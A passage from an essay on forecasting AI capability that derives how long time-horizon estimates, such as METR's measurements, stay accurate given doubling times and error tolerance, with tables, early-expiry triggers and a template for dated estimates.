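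Definitions matter even more for longer-range forecasts. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question without changing its definition could move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Forecasters need to fix the wording, the test and the scoring rule in advance, or they won't know later what kind of error they made.

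### When an estimate expires

An estimate of the best available horizon becomes too low by a factor of $2^{t/D}$ after $t$ months. If the user can tolerate an error of a factor $f$, the estimate expires when the two are equal:

$$t_{\text{expiry}} = D \log_2 f$$

With a tolerance of 1.5 and a doubling time of 3.6 months (10-fold growth a year), the estimate lasts $3.6 \times 0.585 \approx 2.1$ months. The table gives the lifetime in months for other cases.

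| Doubling time | $f = 1.25$ | $f = 1.5$ | $f = 2$ | $f = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 4.3 months | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 7 months | 2.3 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 11.1 |

The tolerance should depend on the decision. Someone choosing which week-long projects to give to agents may need $f = 1.5$, while someone deciding whether to fund a new test suite could probably accept $f = 3$. When the doubling time is disputed, the shortest plausible value gives the safest expiry date.

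An estimate's lifetime starts on the day the model became available, not the day its result appeared. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and it added Opus 4.5 to its tracker 25 days after the model's release. By then, 40% of a 2.1-month lifetime had passed. The tracker's log also shows no new model from 8 May 2026 until at least early September. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the last figure would be about half of what it should be after that gap of almost four months.

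Random error shortens the lifetime further. Suppose the estimate has a standard error of $s$ doublings and the tolerance applies to the typical total error. Then

$$t_{\text{expiry}} = D\sqrt{(\log_2 f)^2 - s^2}$$

METR's usual interval of a factor of two either way corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.5, which shortens the 2.1 months to 1.1. The interval for Opus 4.6 is much wider, so $s$ is larger than $\log_2 1.5$ and the estimate was never accurate enough for that tolerance. More long tasks would help with this, but measuring again sooner wouldn't.

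Users can make an estimate last longer by moving it along the trend instead of leaving it fixed. The remaining error then comes only from using the wrong doubling time. If the user assumes $D'$ when the true value is $D$, the lifetime is

$$t_{\text{expiry}} = \frac{\log_2 f}{\left|1/D - 1/D'\right|}$$

Adjusting an estimate for the trend can double how long it lasts, even if the assumed trend is far off. With $f = 1.5$ and a true doubling time of 3.6 months, an estimate adjusted using a doubling time of 7 months lasts 4.3 months, instead of 2.1 months with no adjustment.

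Runtimes have no steady doubling time, so this rule doesn't apply to them. If they move randomly up and down by a typical $s_1$ doublings a month, their typical drift after $t$ months is $s_1\sqrt{t}$, and the lifetime is $(\log_2 f / s_1)^2$ months. With $f = 1.5$ and $s_1 = 0.3$, that is 3.8 months. An operator can estimate $s_1$ from old logs. In practice, runtimes change mostly when a model or its service changes, so those changes are a better guide to when an estimate expires than elapsed time.

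### Triggers and a template

Some events should make an estimate expire early. The most obvious is a major release, because the best available horizon can jump in a day. Others are a new edition of the test tasks, a correction to the method, and a result near the top of the test's range. For a runtime predictor, the triggers include a change in model version, harness, effort setting or serving speed, and an alarm from the monitoring chart.

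Forecast errors can be a trigger too. One miss is usually noise, but if a method has no bias, three misses in a row in the same direction happen by chance one time in four, and five in a row one time in 16. These odds hold only for forecasts made from separate origins, so Malo and colleagues' eight misses from one trend line would count as roughly one.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose such triggers in advance for their plans. Their examples are AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Both would need a precise test, since companies define automation differently. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if very powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. The table of lifetimes supports this warning, because even at a seven-month doubling time and a tolerance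 of 3, an estimate lasts less than a year.

A dated estimate should carry enough information for a stranger to tell whether it is still good. This is how one might have looked in March 2026:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | 50% time horizon of the best public model that METR has measured |
| Value | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, released 5 February 2026) |
| Random error | 5 to 66 hours, from the choice of tasks only |
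| Test and scoring | TH1.1 tasks; human times of people new to the project; cheating counts as failure |
| Method | Logistic fit, as corrected on 3 March 2026 |
| Assumed doubling time | 3.6 to 7 months |
| Tolerated error from age | A factor of 2 |
| Expires | Late May 2026, at 3.6 months per doubling |
| Expires early if | METR adds a better model, changes the tasks or corrects the method |
| Forecast to score later | Probability that METR reports a horizon of at least 16 hours by 5 August 2026 |

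The last field uses 16 hours because METR considers measurements above that level unreliable with these tasks. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the trend reaches about 32 hours by August, but nobody could have scored that forecast on this suite.

In this case, the release of a better model would have made the estimate obsolete before its expiry date. METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, on 8 May, about two and a half weeks before that date.

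A runtime estimate would list the model version, harness, effort setting, provider and mix of tasks instead of the test and scoring entries. The forecast to score could be the share of the next 50 runs that finish within the predicted 90th-percentile time. An operator with 25 runs a day could score it after two days.
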